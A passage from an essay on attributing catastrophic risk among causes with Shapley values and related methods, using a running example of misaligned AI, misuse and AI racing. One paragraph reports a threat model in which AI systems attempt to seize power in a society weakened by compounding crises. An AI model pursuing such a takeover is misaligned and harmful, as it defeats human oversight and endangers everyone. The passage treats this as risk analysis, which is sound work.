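The shares are 4, 4 and 4 in all three cases, but the policies that would help differ. If the catastrophe needs all three causes, removing any one of them eliminates the risk. If any two are enough, a government must remove two before the risk falls at all. If any one is enough, it must remove all three.

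In every order of arrival, one cause takes all 12 points. It is the last to arrive if the catastrophe needs all three causes, the second if it needs two, and the first if it needs only one. Each cause occupies each position in two of the six orders, so its average is always 24/6 = 4. This result does not depend on additivity. The three causes are interchangeable in every row, so any rule that satisfies symmetry and efficiency must give each of them a third of 12. Dropping efficiency is not enough to fix the problem, since the Banzhaf value differs in the middle row but is still the same in the other two.

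The match between conjunctive and redundant causes holds for every risk function, not just for interchangeable causes. From any table v, build a second one whose entry for S is the risk that disappears when the causes in S are removed from the full list:

v*(S) = v(N) − v(N without S).

In the row where the catastrophe needs all three causes, removing any of them eliminates all 12 points, so v* is the table in which any one cause is enough. Adding a cause i to a set S in v* raises the risk by i's marginal contribution, in the original table v, to the causes that are neither i nor in S. If S is the set of causes that come before i in some order, those other causes come after i, and reversing the order swaps the two groups. The Shapley value gives every order and its reverse the same weight, so each cause has the same average marginal contribution in v and v*. Its share is therefore the same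 whether we measure the risk that causes add or the risk that removing them eliminates.

An example from the literature on explanation shows how much this can hide. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) describe a beetle whose wings grow long if it has either of two mutations and lives at a certain temperature. They argue that people would prefer the temperature as an explanation for the long wings, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. On a 12-point scale, the Shapley value gives 8 points to the temperature and 2 to each mutation. The shares would be the same for a second beetle whose wings grow long either at that temperature, whatever its genes, or at any temperature if it has both mutations. With all three factors present, changing the temperature shortens the first beetle's wings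 but not the second's.

Similar complaints are common in machine learning, where the contributors are a model's input features. *Shapley Sets* (2023) considers a model that computes X₁ + 2X₂X₃, where each feature equals 1 and has an average of zero. The output is 3 and each feature gets a share of 1, although changing X₂ or X₃ affects the output twice as much as changing X₁. Its solution is to give the 2 points from the product to X₂ and X₃ as a group, undivided. Kumar and colleagues note that when a model multiplies independent features with averages of zero, the features get equal shares, even if one has a much larger value than the rest.

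### Nine points with no single owner

In the running example of misaligned AI, misuse and racing, 9 of the 15 points appear only when causes combine. Efficiency requires the rule to assign these points to single causes too, and the Shapley value splits each joint term equally, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) also stresses:

| Cause | Risk alone | Portion of the joint terms | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
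| M, misaligned AI | 4 | 3.33 | 7.33 |
| U, misuse | 2 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| R, racing | 0 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| Sum | 6 | 9 | 15 |

A pie chart of the last column would give misaligned AI 49%, racing 29% and misuse 22%. It would not show that 60% of the risk requires at least two causes, or that racing is a cause in every joint term, so ending the race would eliminate all 9 points of joint risk.

The chart would look the same without any interaction. Suppose misaligned AI always added 7.33 points, misuse 3.33 and racing 4.33, whatever else was present. The total and the three shares would not change, but ending the race would reduce the risk by only 4.33 points, half as much as it does with the interaction.

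### Crowding

Joint terms can also be negative, and dividing them then has a different odd effect. A new hazard can reduce an existing hazard's share even though nothing about the existing hazard has changed. Suppose that engineered pandemics are the only hazard, that they have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the baseline risk is zero. Their share is 50 points. If a second, independent hazard with the same 50% chance appears, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 75%. Since the hazards are interchangeable, each gets 37.5 points, which is a quarter less than pandemics had before.

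Each hazard's share is 12.5 points below its own 50% risk because the hazards overlap. In 25% of cases both would have struck, and the total risk includes those cases only once. The joint term is 75 − 50 − 50 = −25, which is split equally between the two hazards. A third such hazard would lower every share to 87.5/3, or about 29.2 points. As the number of hazards grows, the average share tends to zero because the shares cannot sum to more than 100.

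An agency that published the pandemic share every year would report a fall of 12.5 points, and readers might well credit its pandemic policy. The leave-one-out effect would mislead them more, since it drops from 50 to 25. Only the risk from pandemics alone stays at 50. So efficiency is not the only cause of the problem, and a defender of the axiom can fairly say that 37.5 is the right answer to how much of the 75 belongs to pandemics.

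Crowding matters more when the risks are larger. Two independent hazards of 1% get 0.995 points each, almost the full 1 point. At 20%, roughly what the Delphi panel gave its worst domains, each would get 18 points.

Changing the scale removes crowding between independent hazards. Lee and Wu measure disease by its rate, which they calculate from a probability p as −ln(1 − p) divided by the length of the period. On this scale, a 50% hazard scores 0.693 for one period and two independent ones together score exactly twice that, or 1.386. The pandemic's share therefore stays at 0.693 however many other independent hazards appear. However, few readers can interpret these numbers, and conjunctive causes still interact on this scale.

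### Catastrophes that arise from interaction

How much this matters for catastrophic risk depends on whether joint terms are a small correction or most of the total. Several researchers expect them to be large. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the risk of a global catastrophe, which they define roughly as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, comes from hazards interacting with vulnerabilities inside the global system. A vulnerability is a property that determines how large a catastrophe a given hazard causes. For example, a new virus is a hazard, and dense air traffic is a vulnerability that turns a local outbreak into a pandemic. The researchers expect the worst effects of climate change to come from conflict, famine and mass displacement rather than directly from higher temperatures.

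A vulnerability such as air traffic resembles racing in the running example. Air traffic infects nobody without a virus, so its risk alone is zero and its whole share comes from joint terms. An interaction can also both raise and lower risk. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each one less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Trade and shared infrastructure likewise protect countries from small shocks but expose them to large ones. The sign of a joint term would then depend on how large a catastrophe the analyst chose to count.

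Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, applies the idea to AI. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales claims that harms such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and concentrated wealth would do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. This would make the joint terms positive and large.

Bales's main mechanism is a loss of society's ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state, and repeated attacks can exhaust institutions, much as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Wealthy people may be shielded from the damage and see no reason to act, while disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong. He adds that an attempt by AI systems to seize power would be more likely to succeed in a society weakened this way. This suggests that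 a chart with a separate slice for AI takeover would leave out part of why takeover is dangerous.

These arguments concern mechanisms, and neither paper estimates how large the joint terms are. Bales aims only to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study. He also grants that interactions can reduce harm, since a dramatic accident could lead to regulation that prevents other harms. In a footnote, he says that attributing harm to the separate factors requires care to avoid double counting, and he sets that problem aside.

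Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the total risk, but the resulting division may mean little. *Existential Risk is a single category*, a forum post, describes a nuclear war that partly destroys civilization, after which an extremist group kills everyone with an engineered virus. The post argues that it makes no sense to ask whether the extinction belongs to nuclear weapons or to bioterrorism, and that the answer would not matter anyway. What matters, it argues, is how much each factor contributes to the overall risk and how much an intervention would change that risk. If neither event could have caused extinction without the other, the Shapley value assigns half to each. This avoids an arbitrary choice of main cause, but preventing either event would have prevented the extinction entirely.

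### Publishing more than the shares

Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that a share was never meant to describe a mechanism. The risk function for three causes has seven values that can vary, so any rule that reduces them to three shares loses information. Similarly, economists still use average income even though it doesn't measure inequality, and they publish a measure of inequality next to it.

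The reply is mathematically sound but weak on how people use such numbers. Kumar and colleagues cite a study of data scientists using a popular software package for Shapley values. Many misunderstood what the values represented, yet relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use. Officials reading a chart of AI risk would probably do no better, since they have less training and more reason to want a simple ranking.

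A simple remedy is to publish the joint terms beside the shares. Lee and Wu did something close to this for deaths from oral cancer among men in Taiwan, where many people chew betel quid, a stimulant made with areca nut. They attributed 19.7% of deaths to smoking alone, 18.5% to betel quid alone, 27.1% to the interaction of the two and 34.7% to neither. The four figures sum to 100%, so no death counts twice. A reader can also see that a successful campaign against betel quid would prevent 18.5 + 27.1 = 45.6% of the deaths. If Lee and Wu had split the interaction equally, smoking would have received about 33% and betel quid 32%, and a reader could not have worked out the campaign's effect from those shares alone. Their method assumes, among other things, that neither habit ever prevents the disease, and they admit that their assumptions are hard to check.

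Applied to the running example, the same format would list the five separate amounts from the uniqueness proof. A shorter version would give the 6 points from single causes and an unallocated remainder of 9. Both versions add up to 15, so they keep the protection against double counting that made efficiency attractive, but they don't require every point to belong to a single cause.

Joint terms are less helpful when causes are redundant. If any one of three causes is enough for the 12-point risk, the joint terms are 12 for each cause, −12 for each pair and 12 for all three. These add up to 12, but few people would recognize redundancy in them. The unallocated remainder would be 12 − 36 = −24 points, and readers could at least tell from the negative number that the causes overlap.

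The number of joint terms is a further obstacle. The Delphi study's 24 domains have 276 pairs, and analysts may want to stop there. They would then have to reassign the larger joint terms for the figures to add up to the total. In the running example, the 1 point that requires all three causes would have to go to the pairs, the single causes or some mixture. *Faith-Shap* (2022), a paper on scoring interactions between features, explains that the natural extensions of Shapley's axioms no longer single out one rule when scores stop at a given set size. One earlier proposal adds an axiom that moves all the larger terms to the largest sets that receive a score. *Faith-Shap* criticizes this for inflating those scores at the expense of the smaller sets.

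An option that takes less work is to report each cause's risk alone and its leave-one-out effect next to its share. For the three 12-point structures, the risk alone and the leave-one-out effect are 0 and 12 if the catastrophe needs all three causes, 0 and 0 if any two are enough, and 12 and 0 if any one is enough. Together, these two figures distinguish the three cases, which the shares cannot do. For 24 domains, an analyst would need 50 probabilities: the baseline, the total, one for each domain alone and one for each domain's absence. An exact Shapley value would need the probabilities for all 16,777,216 combinations of domains.

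## Symmetry: whether causes of different kinds should be treated alike

Misaligned AI and racing together create 6 points of risk that neither would create alone. The symmetry axiom requires the Shapley value to split these points evenly, 3 to each, although the two causes are hardly alike. Misaligned AI is a fault in a system, while racing is a situation between companies or states that does harm only by making other dangers worse. A reader might reasonably want to assign more of the 6 points to one of them.

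### From identical causes to equal weights

On its own, the symmetry axiom constrains only causes that behave identically in the risk function, and no two causes in the running example do. People often read into it the stronger claim that every order in which the causes could arrive deserves the same weight. That claim affects every share in the example, and it follows from symmetry combined with the other axioms.

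Symmetry limits how a rule that averages over orders can weight them. By additivity, each joint term can have its own table, as in the uniqueness proof. In the table for the 6 points from misaligned AI and racing, the cause that arrives later in each order gets all 6, but symmetry requires each cause to get 3 on average. The orders in which racing arrives after misaligned AI must therefore carry half the total weight. The same holds for every other pair, since the rule must also work for tables where that pair has a joint term. In a table with only a three-way term, each cause must come last in orders that carry a third of the weight.

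These conditions determine the weight of every order. Misuse comes after misaligned AI in three orders (M, U, R; M, R, U; and R, M, U), which have a total weight of 1/2. It comes last in M, R, U and R, M, U, which have a total weight of 1/3. That leaves 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 for M, U, R, and the same subtraction gives 1/6 for each of the other five. With four or more causes, some unequal weightings produce the same shares (for four causes, 12 well-chosen orders out of the 24 are enough), but any weighting that changes the shares violates symmetry.

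A critic who accepts additivity cannot accept symmetry and object only to the equal weights. The disagreement is about what may count as evidence for giving causes different shares. Misaligned AI and misuse get different shares because their entries in the risk function differ. Symmetry rules out using differences that the risk function does not include, such as which cause came first or whether somebody chose it.

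### Random-order values

The random-order values, which drop symmetry and keep the other three axioms, may weight the orders unequally. In the running example, the results differ widely:

| Orders that count, equally weighted | M | U | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six (Shapley value) | 7.33 | 3.33 | 4.33 |
| Racing first | 10.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Racing before misaligned AI | 10.67 | 3.67 | 0.67 |
| Misuse first | 7.5 | 2 | 5.5 |
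| Misaligned AI before racing | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Racing last | 4 | 2 | 9 |

The Shapley value's 4.33 is one point in racing's range from 0 to 9. *Value theory without symmetry* (2000), which extends the result on random-order values beyond a finite pool of players, uses a picture that makes the whole range visible. Each player arrives at a random time between 0 and 1 and gets credit for what it adds to those already there. Suppose misaligned AI and misuse arrive at independent, uniformly random times and racing arrives at a fixed time t. Racing finds exactly one of the others with probability t(1 − t) for each, and both with probability t². Its expected credit is

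(6 + 2) × t(1 − t) + 9t² = 8t + t².

This is 0 if racing arrives at the start, 4.25 if it arrives halfway and 9 if it arrives at the end. Its average over all arrival times is the Shapley value, 4 + 1/3.

Rejecting additivity as well adds few possibilities. *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games* (1999) derives the random-order values without additivity, as Young derived the Shapley value. It assumes efficiency, the null player axiom, a form of monotonicity, and that a cause's share depends only on its own marginal contributions.

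A smaller family within the random-order values gives each cause a fixed weight and splits every joint term in proportion to its members' weights. If racing has weight 2 and the other causes weight 1, racing gets 4 of the 6 points it shares with misaligned AI, and its total rises from 4.33 to 5.83. *Recovering Weighted Shapley Values from Position Preferences* (Ertemel, 2026) works out when someone's judgments about joint projects fit such weights. The main condition is that the ratio between two members' shares stays the same when other members leave. If three members split a joint term 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the first two must split a term of their own 3/5 and 2/5. An analyst who thinks racing deserves twice as much as misaligned AI, and twice as much as misuse, must therefore give misaligned AI and misuse equal shares of any term they have in common.

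Ertemel lists bargaining strength, entitlement and institutional standing as things the weights may represent. Causes of a catastrophe have none of these, so unequal weights would need a different justification.

### Differences that the risk function leaves out

Some causes affect others. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, argued that symmetry hides this when it splits credit evenly between a cause and its effect. They dropped the axiom, kept the other three, and counted only orders in which known causes come before their effects. In one test, a neural network predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Age, sex, native country and race had to come before eight other features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small share under the ordinary Shapley value but the largest share under this ordering, because it helps predict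 marital status, occupation and working hours, which now came after it.

The argument for favoring the upstream cause is strong when the downstream cause adds nothing new. Suppose a leaked design always leads to a weapon, and the table shows 12 points for the leak alone, 12 for the weapon alone and 12 for both. Symmetry gives each 6. Giving all 12 to the leak makes more sense, although an analyst could also conclude that the list contains the same danger twice and delete an entry. Racing, however, amplifies misaligned AI instead of duplicating it. If racing is counted first because it is upstream, it has nothing to amplify and its share is zero. Its upstream position is therefore a reason to show readers the path from racing to the catastrophe, but not to change the shares. If racing also makes misaligned AI more likely to arise, the table's entries should reflect that. Analysts can define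 those entries by what would happen if someone ended the race.

The causes also differ in that people choose to misuse AI, whereas no single person chooses a race. This matters for blame, which depends on what people believed and intended. Singal and Michailidis (2024), in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*, discuss an example by Friedenberg and Halpern (2019). A committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone thinks should pass, but five members vote no. Shapley-type methods give the five equal shares. Friedenberg and Halpern's measure of blame instead depends on what each member believed about the others' votes and the cost of changing them. For one set of beliefs, the whole committee scores about 0.39 and one of the members who voted no scores about 0.07. A court may need such a figure, but a reckless laboratory and a malicious one that create the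 same danger contribute equally to the risk, so blame should be reported separately.

Governments can also change only some causes. If no policy could prevent misuse, an analyst might treat misuse as part of the baseline, which is the same as putting it first in every order. Misuse then gets only the 2 points it creates alone, and racing's share rises to 5.5. If racing is the only cause a government can change, the other two come first, and racing gets 9, which is its leave-one-out effect.

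These numbers are useful to that government, but the unequal weights reflect its powers, not the causes. Another government, with some control over misuse and none over racing, would get different shares for the same world. Singal and Michailidis also distinguish dividing responsibility after the fact from predicting the effect of an intervention, and they propose their method only for dividing responsibility. A chart for all readers should keep one set of shares and report the leave-one-out effects beside it.

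Time provides the strongest reason for unequal shares. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, point out that under symmetry someone who copies another person's work gets half of that person's credit. The same problem arises in Sempere's example of ten GPT-2 releases, where the Shapley value splits the damage equally although the first release does all of it. If the dates are known, it is clear which nine releases did no damage, and only orders that start with the earliest release match what happened. Before the event, when nobody knows who will release first, an analyst could weight each order by its probability. Equal weights would be right only if all ten were equally likely to be first.

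The argument for dividing credit by the order of events depends on the causes being redundant. When gas fills a room and somebody then strikes a match, an average that counts only this order gives the match credit for the whole explosion. Most people would reject that division, and reversing the order would be no better, since the gas would then get all the credit. When both causes are necessary, knowing which came first does not help to divide their joint term.

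### Two methods that use the causal order

The Priority-Aware Shapley Value, by Lee and colleagues, is a random-order value. A directed graph specifies which causes must come before which others, and orders that violate it get no weight. Numbers assigned to the causes make some of the remaining orders more likely than others.

The method builds each order from last place to first. At each step, the candidates are the causes that no other remaining cause has to follow, and each candidate's chance of being placed there is proportional to its number. Suppose that racing (R) must precede misaligned AI (M), and that misuse (U) has the number 2 while the other two have 1. Misuse and misaligned AI are the candidates for last place, with chances of 2/3 and 1/3. The method then multiplies each chance by the number of candidates at that step, so that equal numbers would give every permitted order equal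 weight. The permitted orders are R, M, U; R, U, M; and U, R, M, with final weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The resulting shares are 10.5 for misaligned AI, 4.17 for misuse and 0.33 for racing.

Lee and colleagues designed the method mainly for valuing training data, where large numbers push suspect contributors towards the end of the order. In one test, eight providers supplied images of handwritten digits to a classifier, and one provider's images were all copies. The ordinary Shapley value gave the copier too much credit, while counting only orders in which the originals came first could make its value negative. Arriving late reduces the copier's credit because its data are redundant. With conjunctive causes, arriving late increases credit. Giving misuse a large number raised its share from 3.67, its value in the table above when racing precedes misaligned AI, to 4.17.

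A strict graph requires a yes-or-no answer even on matters of degree. Lee, Tang and colleagues give the example of a machine-learning conference that counts papers posted before 1 March 2026 as prior work and later ones as concurrent, even if two papers appeared a day apart. Their method penalizes orders that violate an arrow instead of forbidding them. Racing gets 3.11 points if an order that places misaligned AI before racing weighs half as much as one that does not, 1.33 if it weighs a tenth as much, and 0.67 if it has zero weight. They write that the data don't determine the right penalty, so they recommend publishing the shares for a range of penalties.

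The recursive Shapley value, by Singal and Michailidis, instead starts with the sources, the causes with no arrows pointing to them on the graph, and divides the total among them with the ordinary Shapley value. It then divides each source's credit among the arrows that leave it. To calculate each arrow's share, it recomputes the source's credit with some of those arrows blocked and applies the Shapley value again, with the arrows as the players.

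Their simplest example is an outcome Y that is the product of X₁ and X₂, where X₂ always equals X₁. When X₁ changes from 0 to 1, so does Y. X₁ affects Y directly and also through X₂, but neither route produces a change while the other is blocked. Older measures of direct and indirect effects therefore assign zero to both routes, while the recursive value assigns half of the change to each.

In the running example, suppose that racing works through two kinds of hurried release, misaligned systems and systems that attackers can exploit, and that the one point that needs all three causes arises only if both kinds of release are hurried. The sources are misaligned AI, misuse and racing, with their usual 7.33, 3.33 and 4.33 points. Racing's credit would be 3 if only the route through misaligned systems were open, and 1 if only the other route were open. The Shapley value of these figures assigns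 3.17 of racing's points to the route through misaligned systems and 1.17 to the route through exploitable ones. Misaligned releases then get 7.33 + 3.17 = 10.5 points, and exploitable ones get 3.33 + 1.17 = 4.5.

When racing comes first in every order, misaligned AI and misuse get the same 10.5 and 4.5 points, respectively. So racing gets zero in that row of the table because its whole effect is assigned to the dangers it works through. The recursive method shows both levels, and the points at each level sum to 15.

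The two methods treat the axioms differently:

| Method | What it keeps | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Priority-Aware Shapley Value | Efficiency, linearity, null player | Symmetry goes. A joint term goes only to members that no other member has to follow, and the causes' numbers determine how they compete for last place |
| Recursive Shapley value | All four axioms, but for the arrows that leave each cause | Efficiency becomes conservation: the credit that enters a cause equals the credit that leaves it |

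The Priority-Aware value also requires that no share be negative when adding a cause never lowers the total. Singal and Michailidis proved that the recursive value is the only rule that satisfies their four axioms. The recursive value therefore still relies on symmetry among the sources and among the arrows, even though it uses causal order.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticize both approaches in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*. If a cause always comes before its effects in the ordering, it gets no credit for what they produce in combination, as happens to racing when it comes first. Recursive shares add up to more than the total when summed over the whole graph, and they leave out what an intermediate cause contributes by itself. In the running example, the shares of all five boxes add up to 30, but looking at one level at a time avoids this.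 The missing contribution is a more serious problem. If an analyst drew misaligned AI only as a product of racing, the 4 points that it creates without racing would have no source.

Sun and colleagues instead divide the total among the arrows and require only that an arrow into a cause come before the arrows out of it. In their example, X₂ is X₁ plus some noise, and the outcome is the larger of the two. Weighting the two variables equally gives 0.75 to X₁ and 1.25 to X₂. Their method reverses the ranking, giving 1.5 to X₁ and 0.5 to X₂.

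### Whether equal weights are a neutral choice

The usual defence of symmetry is that equal weights avoid an arbitrary choice when there is no agreed reason to favour some orders. Without equal weights, a developers' association in the running example could put racing first and publish a chart that gives it none of the risk, while campaigners for a treaty could put racing last and publish a chart that gives it 60%. Both charts would satisfy efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom.

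The defence works best when nothing distinguishes the contributors. Singal and Michailidis quote a case in which 100 fishermen live by a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. All 100 overfish, and no record shows whose catch was decisive. It is hard to find a better division of responsibility than 1/100 each.

But equal weights depend on how an analyst lists the causes. Suppose she splits racing into a race between companies and a race between states, and the two do harm only together. The 6 points from misaligned AI and racing are now split among three causes, 2 points each, so the two races together get 4 instead of 3. Over all the joint terms, racing's combined share rises from 4.33 to 5.83. Racing would get the same share as a single cause with weight 2, so equal weights on the new list amount to unequal weights on the original. Giving each half of racing a weight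 of 1/2 would restore the original 4.33, but the analyst must then decide which list is the natural one.

Knowing the causal order gives a reason to favour some orderings over others, but it does not determine which. Frye and colleagues offer two ways to use this knowledge. One puts causes before their effects and aims to favour root causes, while the other puts effects first and aims to favour immediate causes. If everyone agrees that racing lies upstream of misaligned AI, the ordering meant to favour root causes gives racing 0.67 points, and the ordering meant to favour immediate causes gives it 8. In this case, each ordering does the reverse of what it is meant to do.

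Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) explain the reversal in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*. They were interested in mobile networks, where a base station's settings affect its load, then the signal and finally what users experience, and an engineer wants to trace a complaint back to the settings. They found that the variable that comes last gets all the credit for the interaction. If the outcome is the product of two independent variables that average zero, the first gets no credit and the second gets all of it, although they matter equally. If the outcome is the square of their sum, the second gets three times as much credit as the first. But when two variables carry the same information, the earlier one gets the credit, as intended. The researchers conclude that the method is not always reliable for finding root causes and recommend using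 it with models that add up a separate effect for each variable. Such a model of the running example would have to omit the 9 disputed points of joint risk.

Causal ordering also ignores how strong a causal link is. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes two features with equal shares of about −1/4. Adding a zero-strength arrow from one to the other changes the shares to about 0 and −1/2. Likewise, an arrow from racing to misaligned AI lowers racing's share from 4.33 to 0.67 whether racing causes most misalignment or hardly any. Graded penalties make the change less abrupt, but someone still has to set them.

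Single arrows may matter less in larger problems. Lee and colleagues added and deleted arrows one at a time in a graph of the 12 census features. Most changes shifted the shares by less than 5% overall, though a few arrows had much larger effects. Their recommendation to check those few carefully is also good advice for anyone drawing a graph of AI risks from expert opinion.

So the defence of symmetry fails for redundant causes whose timing is known, as with the GPT-2 releases, where only one order describes what happened. It still holds for conjunctive causes, even when their order is known, because the order does not settle who should get a joint term. Most of the disputed points in the running example are of this kind. Dividing them equally is a convention that favours nobody on a given list, but the list itself needs a separate justification.

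An analyst can also publish the range of shares that the different orders allow. No joint term in the running example is negative, so a cause never adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one. Its smallest possible share is therefore the risk it creates alone, and its largest is its leave-one-out effect. The ranges are 4 to 11 points for misaligned AI, 2 to 5 for misuse and 0 to 9 for racing. If a chart already shows these two figures beside each share, no further calculation is needed. With negative joint terms, the range can have different endpoints. For example, if any two of three causes are enough to create a 12-point risk, each cause creates no risk alone and has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but a cause that always comes second in the order gets all 12 points.

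## The null player and additivity: which causes count as idle and which risks can be added

It can be hard to tell which causes the null player axiom covers, even though it looks like the safest of the four. Racing creates no risk by itself, but it is not null because it raises the risk from the other two causes. To find out whether a cause is null, an analyst needs the whole table of risks for every combination of causes, and the answer can depend on how the analyst filled it in.

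### Observing a cause and setting it

Suppose, in the logo example, that developers in a race always choose red logos and nobody else does. An analyst asks an expert how likely a catastrophe is, given that certain causes are present. The expert assumes that all other causes are absent unless the named ones imply them. Given misaligned AI and red logos, the expert infers that a race is on and answers 10 points. If the analyst had instead asked about painting the logos red without starting a race, the expert would have answered 4 points, the risk from misaligned AI alone.

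The first question leads to an observational risk function. Each entry is the probability of a catastrophe when someone sees that the causes in S are present. The second leads to an interventional risk function, in which each entry is the probability that would follow if someone put those causes in place. With red logos as a fourth cause, the Shapley shares are:

| Cause | Observational table | Interventional table |
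|---|---|---|
| M, misaligned AI | 8.42 | 7.33 |
| U, misuse | 3.75 | 3.33 |
| R, racing | 1.42 | 4.33 |
| Red logos | 1.42 | 0 |
| Sum | 15 | 15 |

In the observational table, racing and red logos are interchangeable, and whichever comes second in an ordering adds nothing. The logos therefore gain a share, and racing loses two thirds of its share. The Shapley value still satisfies all four axioms in both columns. The null player axiom does not apply to red logos in the observational table because they are not null in it.

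*On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) defines the do-Shapley value as the Shapley value of a table whose entry for a set of causes S is the expected outcome after an intervention, written do(S), that fixes the causes in S from outside. Fixing a variable this way cuts it off from its usual causes, so its value no longer carries information about them. In one of the paper's examples, two variables always take the same value, 0 or 1, because of a hidden common cause, but only the second affects the outcome. If both are 1 and the outcome copies the second, learning either value raises the expected outcome from 0.5 to 1, so the correlation-based Shapley value gives each variable 0.25. The do-Shapley value gives the idle variable 0 and the other 0.5.

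Correlation-based values can rank variables very differently from do-Shapley values. Jung and colleagues simulated data in which three variables had direct effects of 3, 0.4 and 1 on the outcome. They compared each method's ranking with the true do-Shapley ranking using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Across three causal graphs, their own estimator scored 1.0, 0.8 and 0.93, while the correlation-based values scored −0.28, −0.74 and 0.52.

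These simulations had a known answer, but nobody has data on AI catastrophes, so a risk table will come from expert judgment, which depends on how the questions are worded. Asking "How likely is a catastrophe given that developers are racing?" encourages the expert to treat racing as a sign of everything that tends to accompany it, such as weak regulation. Asking "How likely would a catastrophe be if developers began to race and nothing else changed?" doesn't encourage this.

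When we intervene on a cause, we still have to choose whether the other causes may respond. Suppose a government subsidy sets off the race and does nothing else. If racing follows the subsidy, as it would under the do-Shapley value, the table is the same as the observational one for red logos, and the subsidy gets 1.42 points. If racing counts as absent unless it is in S, as in this example's risk function, the subsidy never changes an entry and is null. Its share is then zero, even though the subsidy may be the easiest place to stop the race. Sun and colleagues would also object to the do-Shapley figures, because racing gets credit for influence it only passes on from the subsidy. Their method, which intervenes on the arrows between causes, would give racing nothing here.

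### A symptom with two causes

Correlations can also mislead when two variables have nothing to do with each other until someone observes a third. Statisticians call a variable with two causes a collider. Once the collider's value is known, evidence for one of its causes becomes evidence against the other. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate this with a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose G depends on carbohydrate intake C and on diabetes Y, which is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for the rest:

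G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + noise.

In their model 15% of patients have diabetes, the average carbohydrate intake is 60, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no effect on diabetes. Consider a patient with a glucose reading of 130 after an intake of 100. Without diabetes, such a breakfast leads to a reading of about 125, so the reading needs no further explanation. The chance of diabetes depends on what the doctor knows:

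| Known to the doctor | Chance of diabetes |
|---|---|
| Neither | 15% |
| Breakfast only | 15% |
| Glucose only | 17.7% |
| Breakfast and glucose | 0.04% |

The breakfast adds nothing when it comes first and lowers the chance by 17.7 points when it comes second, so its Shapley value is −8.8 points. Glucose gets −6.1, the average of +2.7 and −15.0. Reading these figures as a list of causes would imply that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

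Martin and Haufe's remedy, the cc-Shapley value (for "causal context"), observes the variable under study but sets the others by intervention. If someone sets the glucose level artificially, it is no longer evidence about either diabetes or breakfast, so breakfast adds nothing in either position and its share is zero. Glucose keeps its −6.1 points. The shares no longer satisfy efficiency, because 8.8 of the 15 points by which the chance fell now belong to no variable. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that their method gives up the equal treatment of variables and, in general, shares that sum to the total.

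Observational shares can also reverse the sign of a real cause. In a second model, where a high body-mass index raises the chance of diabetes, the ordinary Shapley values made it appear to lower the chance, because both glucose measurements in the model were colliders. The cc-Shapley values had the right sign. But they require a correct causal graph and no hidden common causes, and Martin and Haufe admit that both conditions are hard to meet.

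The same problem could arise in a table of AI risk. Reports of near misses rise when systems are misaligned, and they also rise when a law requires companies to report them. An expert who sees many reports and then learns of the law will lower their estimate of misalignment. An observational attribution would therefore show the law as reducing the risk, although it changed only the number of reports.

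Intervening on every variable is the better remedy for dividing a catastrophe among its causes. Martin and Haufe reject it because it also gives zero to glucose, since changing someone's glucose reading does not give them diabetes. They want to identify informative measurements, and glucose is one. A risk chart should instead divide the risk among its causes. Reports of near misses do not cause catastrophes, so analysts should use them as evidence but give them no slice of the chart.

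### Causes that look idle in an incomplete table

A cause can also appear null because the table omits the combination in which it matters. Suppose that losing an emergency shutdown system raises the risk only when misaligned AI, misuse and racing are all present, from 15 points to 18. The full table for these four causes has 16 entries. An analyst short of time might ask experts only about the 11 that cover the baseline, the single causes and the pairs. The lost shutdown system adds nothing in any of these, so it would get a zero share. In the full table its share is 0.75 points, and restoring the system would remove 3 points.

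The analyst's list can have the same effect. If someone studies racing alone and treats misaligned AI and misuse as absent, racing is null.

Showing that one of the 24 domains in the Delphi study is null would require comparing 2²³ pairs of entries, or more than 8 million. If no joint term is negative, it is enough to show that the cause's leave-one-out effect is zero. That effect is the sum of all joint terms that include the cause, so each of those terms must also be zero. This test fails for redundant causes, whose leave-one-out effects can all be zero even though the causes are not null.

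### Averaging the tables of several experts

Additivity is at its most useful when experts disagree. If two experts each fill in a table, an analyst can average the tables entry by entry and then compute the shares, or compute each expert's shares and then average those. Under an additive rule, the results are the same. Suppose one expert's table gives the first cause 9 points and the second cause 1, and the other expert's table gives them 0.5 and 1.5:

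| | First cause | Second cause | Total | First cause's percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 9 | 1 | 10 | 90% |
| Expert B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 25% |
| Average of the points | 4.75 | 1.25 | 6 | 79% |
| Average of the percentages | | | | 57.5% |

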